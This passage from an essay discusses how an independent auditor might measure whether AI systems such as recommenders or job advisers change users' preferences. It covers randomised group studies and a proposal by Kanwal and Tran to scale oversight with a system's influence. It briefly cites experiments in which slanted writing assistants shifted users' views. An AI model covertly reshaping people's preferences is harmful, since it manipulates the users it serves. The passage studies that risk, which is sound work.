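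Even an independent body would need to measure her preferences to find out whether the system had changed them. It would have to infer them from what she says and does, and its questions may change her answers too. An auditor could randomly assign large groups of users to different systems and give everyone the same interview at the end. That could show the average influence, as in the experiments with slanted writing assistants, but not how much the system had changed one woman's price for a minute. Kanwal and Tran argue that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, much as the building code requires effort in proportion to the importance of the question. A film recommender might then need only occasional checks of this kind, while a system that advises people on jobs for months would need them before its release and again while people are using it.
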